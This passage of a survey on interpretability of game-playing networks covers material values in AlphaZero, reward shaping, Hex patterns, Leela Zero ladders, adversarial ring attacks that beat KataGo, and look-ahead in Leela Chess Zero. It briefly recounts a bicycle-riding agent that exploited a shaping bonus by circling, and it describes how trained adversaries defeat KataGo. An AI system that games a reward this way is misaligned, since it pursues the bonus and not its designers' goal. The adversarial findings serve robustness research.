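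Kramnik's account suggests that material first acquired a roughly fixed value and later counted for less when an attack was strong enough, which is the direction of change the third test is meant to detect. But AlphaZero chooses its moves in games by searching, and McGrath and colleagues note that the search can go deeper as the policy head learns to discard bad moves. Some of the improvement in judgement may therefore come from the search rather than the value head.

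A network can learn to value material and mobility without self-play. In *DeepChess*, David, Netanyahu and Wolf (2016) trained a network on positions from existing games between computers, telling it only which side had won. It learned to pick which of two positions came from a game White won. They then showed it pairs of nearly identical positions that differed in a single feature, and found that it had learned the values of the pieces as well as mobility and king safety. It often preferred a position with attacking chances to one with an extra pawn or two.

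David and colleagues present this preference as a strength of a network that does more than add up features. The preference alone doesn't prove that the network does more, since a fixed formula with a large enough bonus for attacking chances would also give up a pawn. Their training data is more revealing. They left out positions in which the next move was a capture, because the opponent usually recaptures at once and the advantage disappears. A count of pieces predicts the result well only when no exchange is under way, so even a heuristic has to account for exchanges.

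### Piece values under different rules

If a piece is valuable only because it helps to win, its value should change when the rules of winning or moving change. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch for each of nine chess variants. For each variant, they used 10,000 fast self-play games to fit the same kind of tanh formula, predicting the actual result, z, from piece counts. The weights therefore describe what pieces contributed to winning in those games, not the values the value head assigned to them. Dividing by the pawn's weight gives the values below.

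| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo: pawns may always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways: pawns may also step sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The lower numbers mostly reflect stronger pawns, whose powers the new rules extend. A queen is worth about 3.1 knights in classical chess, 3.2 in Torpedo and 3.3 in Pawn-sideways, so the balance between those two pieces hardly changes. In Torpedo, a pawn promoted with a two-square move in 28.7% of games. In Pawn-sideways, players often traded a knight or bishop for two pawns, which is consistent with the estimates.

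This is good evidence about where the values come from, but much weaker evidence about how a trained network uses them. Tomašev and colleagues trained a separate network for each set of rules, so networks that simply stored the value of each piece would produce the same table. The equivalent of the free drink in the mouse experiment would be to change, after training, what a pawn can do, but the network's input does not describe the rules, so it could not detect the change. A fair test has to keep the rules fixed and use positions where the board itself shows that a piece or a move has lost its usefulness.

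Self-capture chess, another of the variants, comes a little closer to such a test. Players may take their own pieces, and about 1% of AlphaZero's self-captures removed its own queen. Tomašev and colleagues say these captures were mostly unnecessary and happened in winning positions, and point out that AlphaZero had no incentive to win quickly. A high value placed on queens for their own sake would have prevented these captures. But a fixed weight inside the tanh formula would not, because losing a queen can barely lower the output when it is near +1. AlphaZero was also searching, and the queen isn't needed if the search finds another way to win.

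### When a bonus for material changes the best play

Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes reward a learner for intermediate progress because the real reward may come too rarely or too late to guide learning. This practice is called reward shaping. AlphaZero received no such bonus, but the theory of when bonuses are harmless gives an exact way to distinguish material as a guide to winning from material as a second goal.

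A badly designed bonus can replace the original goal. Klassen (2016) quotes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in his lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, in which an agent learned to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Let Φ, the potential, assign a number to every state s. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ is

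F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. AlphaZero trains without discounting, so for chess γ = 1 and the bonus is just the change in Φ. Over a game that runs from s₀ to s_N, all the intermediate terms cancel:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every line of play from a given position shares the same Φ(s₀). If Φ is also the same at the end of every game, the bonuses add the same constant to every line, so the best policy stays the best. Riding in a circle earns no net bonus because the rider returns to the same potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, clarifies that single steps around the circle can still earn a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its total return by looping. Ng and his co-authors also proved that, without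 further assumptions about how the environment works, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

The original theorem concerns a single agent. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends it to games with several players, each with their own potential. The bonuses then leave the game's Nash equilibria unchanged. These are the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

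We can compare two bonuses using the earlier smothered mate example, this time with level material at the start. The plain bonus gives White 0.2 for each point of material White captures. The potential-based bonus uses a potential Φ equal to 0.2 times White's material lead during the game and 0 once the game is over. White can either sacrifice the queen and give mate, or keep the queen and win a rook and a knight (8 points) but let Black escape with a draw.

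| Line | Result | With the plain capture bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice and mate | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1.8 + 1.8 = 1 |
| Win 8 points, then draw | 0 | 0 + 1.6 = 1.6 | 0 + 1.6 − 1.6 = 0 |

The plain bonus makes the draw look better than the win. The potential-based bonus deducts 1.8 from White's reward when White loses the queen and returns it when the game ends.

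That final adjustment is essential, even when the penalty for losing pieces equals the bonus for capturing them. Without it, the winning line would score 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and the drawing line 1.6. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, identifies this as a general problem in tasks that end, as games do. In his example, one ending has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the totals are 110 and 1,000, so the learner chooses the wrong ending. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

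Grześ also notes that search programs cut off many lines before the task is finished, and that the state where a line stops then counts as final. AlphaZero's search does this, using the value head's estimate to score the position where it stops. If it stops just after the rook takes the queen, and the estimate still includes a fixed penalty for the missing queen, nothing cancels that penalty. A stored preference for material is therefore harmless only if further calculation follows the line far enough to cancel it. In a network running without search, the layers themselves would have to do that calculation.

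Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner receiving potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potential as its estimate of each state's value. Using a potential based on material is therefore like starting with the guess that more pieces mean a better result, which experience then corrects. The material value in a trained network resembles such a guess, but the network's weights stay fixed during play, so any correction for the current position has to come from computation rather than further learning.

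### Stalemate and zugzwang

Under the rules of chess, there are positions in which material and mobility stop helping. A player who is not in check but has no legal move is in stalemate, and the game is drawn. Reducing the opponent's moves is usually good, so a mobility heuristic will favour it, but taking away the last one can turn a winning position into a draw.

Suppose Black has only a king, on h8, and White has a king on f6 and a queen on g5, with White to move. Moving the queen to g7 is checkmate, but moving it to g6 is stalemate, which is a draw. Both moves leave White a queen ahead and Black with no legal moves, so neither the material balance nor the number of moves open to Black distinguishes the win from the draw.

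If Black also has a pawn on a5, far from the kings, then after White's queen goes to g6, Black's only legal move is to push the pawn, and White mates on the next move. The pawn gives Black more material and mobility, but it also means that the queen move now wins for White. A network that counts both features in the usual way should rate the move slightly lower after the pawn is added. A network that accounts for how the features affect winning should no longer rate it poorly. The test has to use the position before the queen moves, because stalemate ends the game and leaves nothing to estimate.

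Even if the network passes, it may be relying on a learned pattern. Lone kings in corners are common in endgames, so training could easily produce a rule against placing the queen a knight's move away from a cornered king when Black has nothing else to move. Stalemates in the middle of the board, with several blocked pawns, would be harder to cover with stored patterns.

Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero on a chess variant in which stalemate is a win, and 37.2% of the decisive games ended in stalemate. They consider this figure inflated because AlphaZero often chose stalemate when mate was also possible. Since AlphaZero does not always prefer mate when both win, any preference for mate under classical rules, where stalemate is a draw, presumably comes from the difference in result. Like the comparison of piece values, this one is between separately trained networks.

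In zugzwang, a player would be safe if they could pass, but every legal move makes their position worse. For example, White might have a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, while Black has a king on f4 and a pawn on e5. Each king protects its own pawn and attacks the other, and neither pawn can move. Whoever has to move must therefore move their king away from their pawn, which loses the pawn and eventually the game.

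Material is equal here, and each king has five legal moves on its turn, so a formula based on differences in material and mobility predicts about 0, plus a constant b for having the move. If b is positive, because having the move is usually an advantage, the prediction has the wrong sign. The five moves are worth nothing because they all lose. A spare pawn move elsewhere would be worth a great deal because it would force the opponent to move instead. If mobility is a subgoal, the network should give that pawn move a large value and the five king moves almost none, whereas a heuristic that counts moves would value all six equally.

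### What a linear fit can show

The regression on AlphaZero's value head shows that its estimates rise with material and mobility across ordinary positions, and it shows when in training this began. This evidence is somewhat closer to the second test, use, than evidence from a probe, because it concerns the network's output. But like probing, regression measures only correlation, so the value head may be responding to something that goes along with mobility, such as having more pieces. When features overlap like this, the weight on each one depends partly on which others the regression includes.

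The main obstacle to the third test is averaging, because the fit gives each concept a single weight across all positions. A network that gave the queen full value in 99 positions out of 100 and no value in the other would produce almost the same fit as one that always gave it full value. Minimising the absolute difference makes this worse, because large errors in a few positions affect the fit less than they would if squared. Stalemates, zugzwangs and sound queen sacrifices are also rare in the human games that supplied the positions.

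The same formula could test for context if researchers added a term. Let m be the material lead, and let e equal 1 in positions where an endgame database or a deep search shows that the lead does not help, and 0 elsewhere:

v̂ = tanh(w₁m + w₂me + b)

If the network gives material a fixed bonus, w₂ should be zero. If it treats material as a subgoal, w₁ + w₂ should be close to zero, because material would then add almost nothing to the evaluation where it is useless. An intermediate result would be the hardest to interpret, since the network could be calculating some of these positions correctly or using a heuristic that covers the most common exceptions. Distinguishing between these explanations requires matched pairs of positions, like the endgame with and without the black pawn.

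## Threats, ladders and living groups in Go and Hex networks

All stones in Go are alike, so a Go network cannot store a separate value for each type of piece, as a chess network can for queens and rooks. A player can lose a group of stones, and the group's value depends largely on whether the opponent can capture it. Threats and the safety of groups are therefore the closest Go has to threats and material in chess. A program can easily count a group's liberties, but working out whether the group will live may require following a long sequence of moves. A network could carry out some version of that calculation or judge the group by its shape.

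### Probes trained on players' comments

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used Go players' written comments instead of defining most of these concepts. The comments came from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games move by move. The 9,524 games on full-size boards contain 458,182 comments. For each of the 30 most common Go terms, the researchers trained linear probes to predict whether the comment on a position contained that term. They probed a network that had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played like a strong amateur, and ELF OpenGo, which had learned from self-play.

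Each score is the probability that the probe ranks a random position whose comment contains a given word, such as "atari", above a random position whose comment does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe predicts | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| "Atari" in the comment | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Eye" (an empty space that a group surrounds) | 0.67 | 0.73 |
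| "Cut" (a move that keeps two groups apart) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| "Alive" | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Average of all 30 terms | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Average of four patterns computed from the board | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The four patterns in the last row are cuts, eyes, ladders and walls, which the researchers detected with fixed rules. The score for a word such as "atari" seems to measure mainly how predictable the commentators are, so the scores don't show that the networks encode cuts and eyes well but threats badly. Commentators often leave an atari unmentioned because both players can see it, and they discuss others that never appeared on the board. The imitation network's input sorts the stones by colour and by number of liberties, so it already contains which stones are in atari, yet the probe for the word reaches only 0.69.

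A high score can also mislead. Tomlin and colleagues tested 60 ordinary words as a control, and "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, well above every term for threats or safety. They suspect that the word often appears alongside certain Go concepts. Similar associations may raise the scores of the terms for threats, for example if commentators write "atari" more often in the middle of a fight.

Probes found the four board patterns most easily in early layers and the commentators' terms most easily in later ones. Reviewers usually comment on an atari because they think it matters, so the later layers may contain something closer to a threat's importance than to its presence. This interpretation is tentative because the labels are so noisy.

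### Bridges in Hex

Researchers can build cleaner tests in Hex, a simpler game in which players take turns filling hexagonal cells. Each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain of pieces. There are no captures or draws. The most basic pattern is the *bridge*, two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them, each touching both pieces. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces. A bridge is a safe connection as long as its owner answers the threat.

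In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied nine patterns in an AlphaZero-style agent for 9-by-9 Hex. They tested separately whether the network represents a pattern and whether the agent uses it to win. To test representation, they generated 2,500 boards per pattern. Some contained the pattern among random enemy pieces, and others had the same pieces scattered. They compared each probe with a control trained on boards whose cells they had rearranged in a fixed way. These boards carry the same information, but adjacent cells no longer touch, so a probe that does much better on the real boards is using something the network has learned about Hex.

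The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern. To test the bridge, the researchers placed it in the middle of a chain that otherwise reached both edges. They gave the opponent a chain that would win if it broke through the bridge, and had the opponent play into one of the bridge's two empty cells. The agent passed if it filled the second cell, and any other move lost the game. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven patterns that help a player connect.

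The agent's behaviour began to improve before probe accuracy did. About halfway through training, the search started to find the right replies, the policy head then learned to predict them, and the patterns became detectable in the network. The agent could thus defend a bridge before its network appeared to encode bridges, because the search could find that every other move lost.

The other gap concerned dead cells, which are empty cells that cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. Probes detected these less well than the other patterns, and at the end of training the agent still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. Its training, like AlphaZero's in chess, does not reward quick wins, so it did little to discourage these moves. In one position Black could win immediately, but most of 100 searches favored a move that won a turn later.

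Because the agent is indifferent to how quickly it wins, Lovering and colleagues tested it on boards where any move that didn't complete the pattern lost at once. When they removed the opponent's chain, so that other moves were no longer immediate losses, the agent completed the patterns less often. They attribute this to the agent taking a longer route to victory. The comparison resembles the third of the four tests. A fixed preference for completing bridges should have affected both sets of boards about equally.

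A more elaborate rule could still explain the difference. The researchers acknowledge that all their forced tests might only require stopping a chain that is about to win, and a network could recognise such chains without working out anything about bridges. They also did not alter the network's representation of a bridge to see whether the agent would then miss the reply. Du's work on ladders in Go included that kind of intervention.

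### How Leela Zero judges a ladder

A ladder begins when the attacker puts a group in atari and leaves it only one way to escape. The defender extends the group by one stone, giving it two liberties. The attacker fills one of them, which puts the group in atari again, and the defender has to extend in another direction. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board until they reach the edge, where the defender runs out of room and loses the whole group.

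The defender's group can escape if another of the defender's stones lies in the ladder's path. When the group reaches this *ladder breaker*, it connects to it and gains liberties, leaving the attacker with a string of weak stones. Starting a ladder can therefore be excellent or terrible depending on a single stone on the far side of the board. Each step along the diagonal takes two moves by each player, so the group might reach that stone only after 30 moves.

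Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, investigated how Leela Zero deals with this problem without search. Its input contains the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and the side to move, but nothing about liberties or ladders. Du generated 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a breaker. On average, the policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. (These figures come from averaging the logarithms of the probabilities.)

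Du then used activation patching to find where this difference arises, transferring activations from the board with a breaker to the run without one. Leela Zero has 40 layers with 256 *channels* each, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. For each replacement, Du calculated

effect = (log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without)

where p is the probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0 means that the replacement made no difference, and an effect of 100% means that the network responded as if the breaker were there.

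Replacing channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, while the next most important channel had an effect of only 15.7%. The two log probabilities are −0.925 and −3.375, so an effect of 79.9% lowers the first to about −2.88, or a probability of 5.6%. Changing 1,805 numbers early in the network was therefore enough to make it reject most ladders that worked, which clearly meets the second test.

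The network also appears to meet the third test, because it favours the ladder when the ladder works and avoids it when it doesn't. But it does not appear to do this by planning. Information in Leela Zero travels at most two points per layer, so a breaker eight points away cannot affect the ladder move until about the fourth layer. Du found that the network had essentially computed whether the ladder works by then. The ladder would take about 30 moves to reach that breaker, far more than the network could plausibly simulate one after another in four or five layers. Du did find channels whose activations resembled the ladder being played out, but patching showed that they did not contribute to the computation.

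Channel 118 seems to register a stone in a place where it could break a ladder, so it is not a threat detector either. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that the ladder no longer existed, the policy changed completely, but the channel's activations stayed nearly the same. Other parts of the network must therefore recognise the ladder itself. Du concludes that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics, not internal search.

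Because every move in a ladder is forced, this shortcut of looking along the diagonal usually gives the same answer as playing the moves out, and human players can use it too. The two methods should give different answers in unusual positions, such as when the defender's stone lies on the path but the ladder puts it in atari just before reaching it, so that the attacker can capture it first. A network that calculated the sequence would still start the ladder, whereas one that only checked for a stone on the diagonal would not. Du's pairs used simple breakers, so they cannot settle how far the rule extends.

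The study also leaves much of the mechanism unexplained. Du examined ladders running in one direction, and later work found a similar early feature for each of the other three directions. These four features don't settle whether the network stores patterns or uses a general procedure, because convolutional networks do not automatically apply what they learn in one orientation to another and would have to learn even a real calculation four times. Du also identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help to form the breaker signal, but together they accounted for only 31.5% of the effect. A result about ladders also need not hold for other tactics or other games, as the patching experiments on look-ahead in chess will show.

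### What KataGo does not have to learn

Repeating Du's experiment on KataGo would be less informative. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, lists what the program calculates before a position reaches the network:

- stones with one, two or three liberties
- stones that the opponent could capture in a ladder, both now and on the two previous turns
- moves that would catch an opposing group in a ladder
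- areas so secure that they would stay safe even if the opponent made any number of moves in a row

KataGo is given atari and ladders as input features, so a probe that finds them in its activations may only be detecting the input. KataGo doesn't need these features, but in Wu's comparison runs, a version without them and without two small rules about ending the game needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength.

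KataGo's designers also supply part of the training signal for group safety by having the network predict who will own each point. The corresponding term in its loss is

−w Σ_l Σ_p o(l, p) log ô(l, p)

where o(l, p) is 1 if player p ends up owning point l, 0 if not, and 0.5 if the players share it. The network's prediction is ô, and w sets how much the term counts. If a player loses because one corner group dies, the result alone gives no indication of which part of the board the network misjudged. The ownership term produces a large error in that corner. Without this target and a similar one for the score, training took about 1.65 times as long.

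So when KataGo's activations show which groups will survive, this is partly because its designers trained it to predict that. This doesn't mean KataGo values safe groups for their own sake, because the ownership term rewards correct predictions equally whether a group survives or dies. The bonus for captured material discussed earlier is different because it can change the best play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) adds that KataGo does not use these extra outputs to choose its moves. The concept of ownership must therefore influence play through its connection with winning.

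### Circular groups that KataGo leaves to die

Even with this help, KataGo badly misjudges one kind of group. Wang and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary's search was similar to AlphaZero's but used KataGo's own policy head to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The table gives the adversary's results against the strongest KataGo network of the time.

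| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary is weak at Go. It earned a novice rank on a public server, and amateurs beat it easily. It wins by getting KataGo to build a chain of stones that connects to itself in a ring. First the adversary creates a small group that appears to be dead, and KataGo surrounds that group with the ring. The adversary then gradually encloses the ring from the outside. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, this took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

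KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of these games. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. On average, KataGo could still have saved itself until about six to eight moves before the ring was captured, so the danger was not too far ahead for the search to find. The network's evaluations guide the search, which therefore spends little time on attacks against a group that the network rates as safe. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move, and let it search a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five.

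The network's activations suggest where the error arises. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was closed in one and broken in the other. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. In a later network trained to resist the attack, the same channels had changed in much the same way as when the ring was broken. The network evidently responds to a closed ring in some way. But the researchers did not alter those channels to see whether the network's judgement of the group improved, so this evidence is weaker than Du's on ladders.

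Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions taken from the attack. Within months, the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network. It used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

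Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by testing three defences, each against newly trained adversaries. The first, KataGo's own, was another year or more of training on such positions. The second alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, each time training the defender against the latest adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. In all the games below, the defending program searched 65,536 positions per move, enough to play at least as well as top humans.

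| Defence | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| Self-play from ring positions (KataGo network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. A separate adversary trained from an early starting point against the nine-round defender won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Each defender learned to beat the attacks in its training, but this did not carry over well to rings of other sizes or with different stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say humans find all these variations about equally easy to handle.

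No published defence has removed the weakness. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but the third row of the table gives little reason to expect that changing the architecture will fix it. KataGo's developer, David Wu, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### Whether networks work out that a group is safe

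These attacks suggest that KataGo recognises safe groups by their appearance and never calculates whether they are safe. Wu offered a more specific explanation in a 2023 comment on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He argued that handling large rings correctly would take a more complicated algorithm and use more of the network's capacity. Such rings matter in probably fewer than 0.1% of games, so training rarely rewards the network for learning that algorithm. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common, and a few layers can detect them.

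This would mean that the network does work something out, but with a method that is reliable only for ordinary shapes. For example, each stone might pass the number of liberties it has found to the next stone in its group, layer by layer. This would give the right totals for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the count could travel all the way around and include the same liberties again, so the group would appear to have more than it does. Nobody has found this procedure in a network, though Du suggested looking for a liberty-counting mechanism that would explain the attack.

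Miscounting liberties can hardly be the full explanation for KataGo, because its input marks every stone with three liberties or fewer. The network therefore has this information before the ring is down to its last liberty, but its estimate often changes only one move before the capture. Perhaps it evaluates the ring as if it had eyes and so did not need many liberties. The limited reach of convolutions is not the cause either, since the transformer also fails, although a transformer may learn a similar method from the same kind of games. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, since a program that never builds threatening rings against itself gets no practice in judging them.

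Matched positions can help separate calculation from recognition. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) applies them to a Go agent based on a language model. The test used 1,000 pairs of positions in which a given move puts a group in atari in one position but not in the other. The model was right about both positions in only 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it answered "atari" both times. It seems to recognize groups that look short of liberties without reliably checking whether exactly one remains. A language model's errors are weak evidence about networks trained by self-play, but the same design would work for Leela Zero, which has to find the liberties itself.

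Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, took a different approach and measured how combinations of stones affect KataGo's value estimate. They chose ten stones in a position, left the rest of the board as it was, and recorded the estimate with different subsets of the ten removed. The effect that belongs to a set of stones S as a whole is

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

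where v(T) is the logarithm of White's odds of winning when only the stones in T remain out of the ten. For two stones, this is the value with both present, minus the values with each one alone, plus the value with neither. It is zero if the stones contribute independently. Between 80% and 85% of the possible combinations had a negligible effect, but most of those that mattered involved many stones.

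Zhou and colleagues regard these large combinations as special shapes that the network has memorised for particular positions, and they look for simpler ones that recur. However, a network that calculated captures correctly would also produce large combinations. If eight stones fill all the liberties of a group, for example, removing any one of them saves the group, so the capture depends on all eight. We therefore cannot infer from the size of a combination whether the network calculated or remembered. The researchers also found that removing stones distorts the estimates, because it creates positions unlike those in training, where both sides have about the same number of stones.

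KataGo does give heavy weight to losing the ring, since its estimated chance of winning collapses as soon as it detects the coming capture. Its error is in assessing the danger. In the third test, a network that leaves a group undefended may therefore have calculated that it can win without the group, or it may have wrongly assessed the group as safe.

Wang and colleagues found that an adversary that did well against later versions of KataGo did worse against a much earlier one. Their Go expert suspected that the earlier version judged the positions no better but played more defensive moves when far ahead, including unnecessary captures, and that some of these moves happened to save its large group. If so, training partly replaced a habit of answering threats with a judgement about which threats need an answer. Developing a subgoal should produce this change, but so would refining a heuristic.

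KataGo's ownership output makes a fairer experiment possible. Researchers could select positions in which it predicts that a group will die unless KataGo defends it, which would show that the network has detected the danger. They could then change the score elsewhere on the board so that the group decides the game in one version and makes no difference in the other. If the network protects groups only because they help it win, its preference for the defensive move should largely disappear in the second version. That version should also contain another move that decides the result, because the network might have little preference between moves in a game it has already won.

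## Causal tests of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Zero appears to judge ladders without representing the moves in between. A network that judged every sequence this way would fail the fourth test, because it would have no later state to aim for when choosing a move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined whether Leela Chess Zero, with its search switched off, represents moves beyond the next one and uses them to decide, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

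Jenner and colleagues used the 15-layer transformer version of Leela, which has about 109 million parameters and 768 activations for each square in every layer. The policy head scores a move using only the final activations of the squares the piece leaves and lands on. They guessed that earlier layers similarly store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve, which gave them specific places to intervene.

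### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

The researchers started with 900,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess. Each has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. They numbered both sides' moves in one sequence, so the second move is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's next move.

In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, checking the black king in the corner on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the h7 pawn. This opens the column in front of the king, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. As in the smothered mate, White starts by giving up a piece.

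Many Lichess puzzles can be solved from the look of the position, so Jenner and colleagues filtered them with a much smaller network of 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one clear continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

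Activation patching also needs an altered copy of each position. The researchers tried adding a pawn, removing one, or moving some other piece. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% but hardly affected the small network's probability for it. From these, they chose the one that altered the small network's move probabilities least. Such changes should have little effect on a network that relies on shallow features of the board. In the example, the change is on h6, which lies between the rook's future square and the king, so a piece there would block the check.

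### Three lines of evidence

Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how far this lowered the log odds of the right move:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the move's probability. In the early layers, the altered square had the largest effect, as it must, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, the landing square of the first move dominated, because the policy head uses its activations directly. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move stood out.

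| Square patched in layer 10 | Average fall in log odds | A probability of 50% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Landing square of the third move | 1.88 | 13% |
| Strongest of the 61 other squares | 0.55 | 37% |

The second row excludes the altered square and the first move's landing square. This comparison is demanding because the researchers picked the most influential of the 61 squares separately for each puzzle. If the third move's square mattered only because it is usually in a busy part of the board, some neighbouring square should often have mattered as much. The same interventions also lowered the value head's estimate of the player's winning chances, so the information affects both outputs.

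The second line of evidence concerns how this information reaches the first move. Leela's transformer passes information between squares through 360 attention heads. For each square, a head calculates 64 weights that determine how much that square draws from every square of the board, or 4,096 weights in all. When the researchers patched the output of one head at a time, L12H12, the 12th head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect.

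In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In the example, this is the link from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time". When they set this single weight to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

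Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. The researchers identified 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they took the heads for the type of piece making the third move and blocked the information those heads carried from its landing square. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still register the move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

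This result is more relevant to means and ends than the link from h4 to g6, because it suggests that the network uses what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached. The heads probably also have simpler uses, such as registering which squares a rook attacks now, but the intervention targeted a square the rook was not yet on.

The third line of evidence is a probe. It takes the landing square of the first move, t, as given and calculates a score for every square y:

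score(y) = (U**h**_y) · (V**h**_t)

Here **h**_y holds the 768 activations of square y, and U and V are learned matrices that each reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers. The probe predicts the square with the highest score for the third move. L12H12 calculates part of its weights in the same way. After layer 12, the probe was right in 92% of puzzles it had not trained on. The same probe was right in 15% on an untrained copy of Leela, so most of its accuracy must depend on what Leela learned in training. A harder test would be to compare Leela with the small network, which has learned chess but misses these tactics.

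The probe alone would show only that the third move is encoded. The interventions are separate experiments that do not use the probe's directions. Jenner told Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often damaged Leela's play, but random changes could do as much damage. The team also had no result in which adding a direction made Leela prepare a different follow-up.

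### How far ahead the network looks

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network to look for the player's fifth and seventh moves. Probes could still find the squares those moves landed on, but accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was only slightly better than on an untrained network. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, so the seventh move is probably near the limit of how far Leela can look ahead in one forward pass.

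The effect of the fifth move depended heavily on how the moves before it fitted together.

| Third, fourth and fifth moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves to another square | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| The player's fifth move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weak |

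Cruz found the same order for the first three moves and, less clearly, for the fifth to seventh. L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth and seventh moves in some puzzles. A network that had memorised two-step tricks would be unlikely to treat later parts of a line like the first. The mechanism therefore seems to respond to the relationship between moves, regardless of where they occur in the line.

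L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more when it does not. In some types of puzzle, no single head has much effect.

### Whether it considers more than one line

Looking ahead along a single line of play falls short of search, which compares several lines. A network could consider one promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line fails. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares lines, because every puzzle in their main dataset has one clearly best line.

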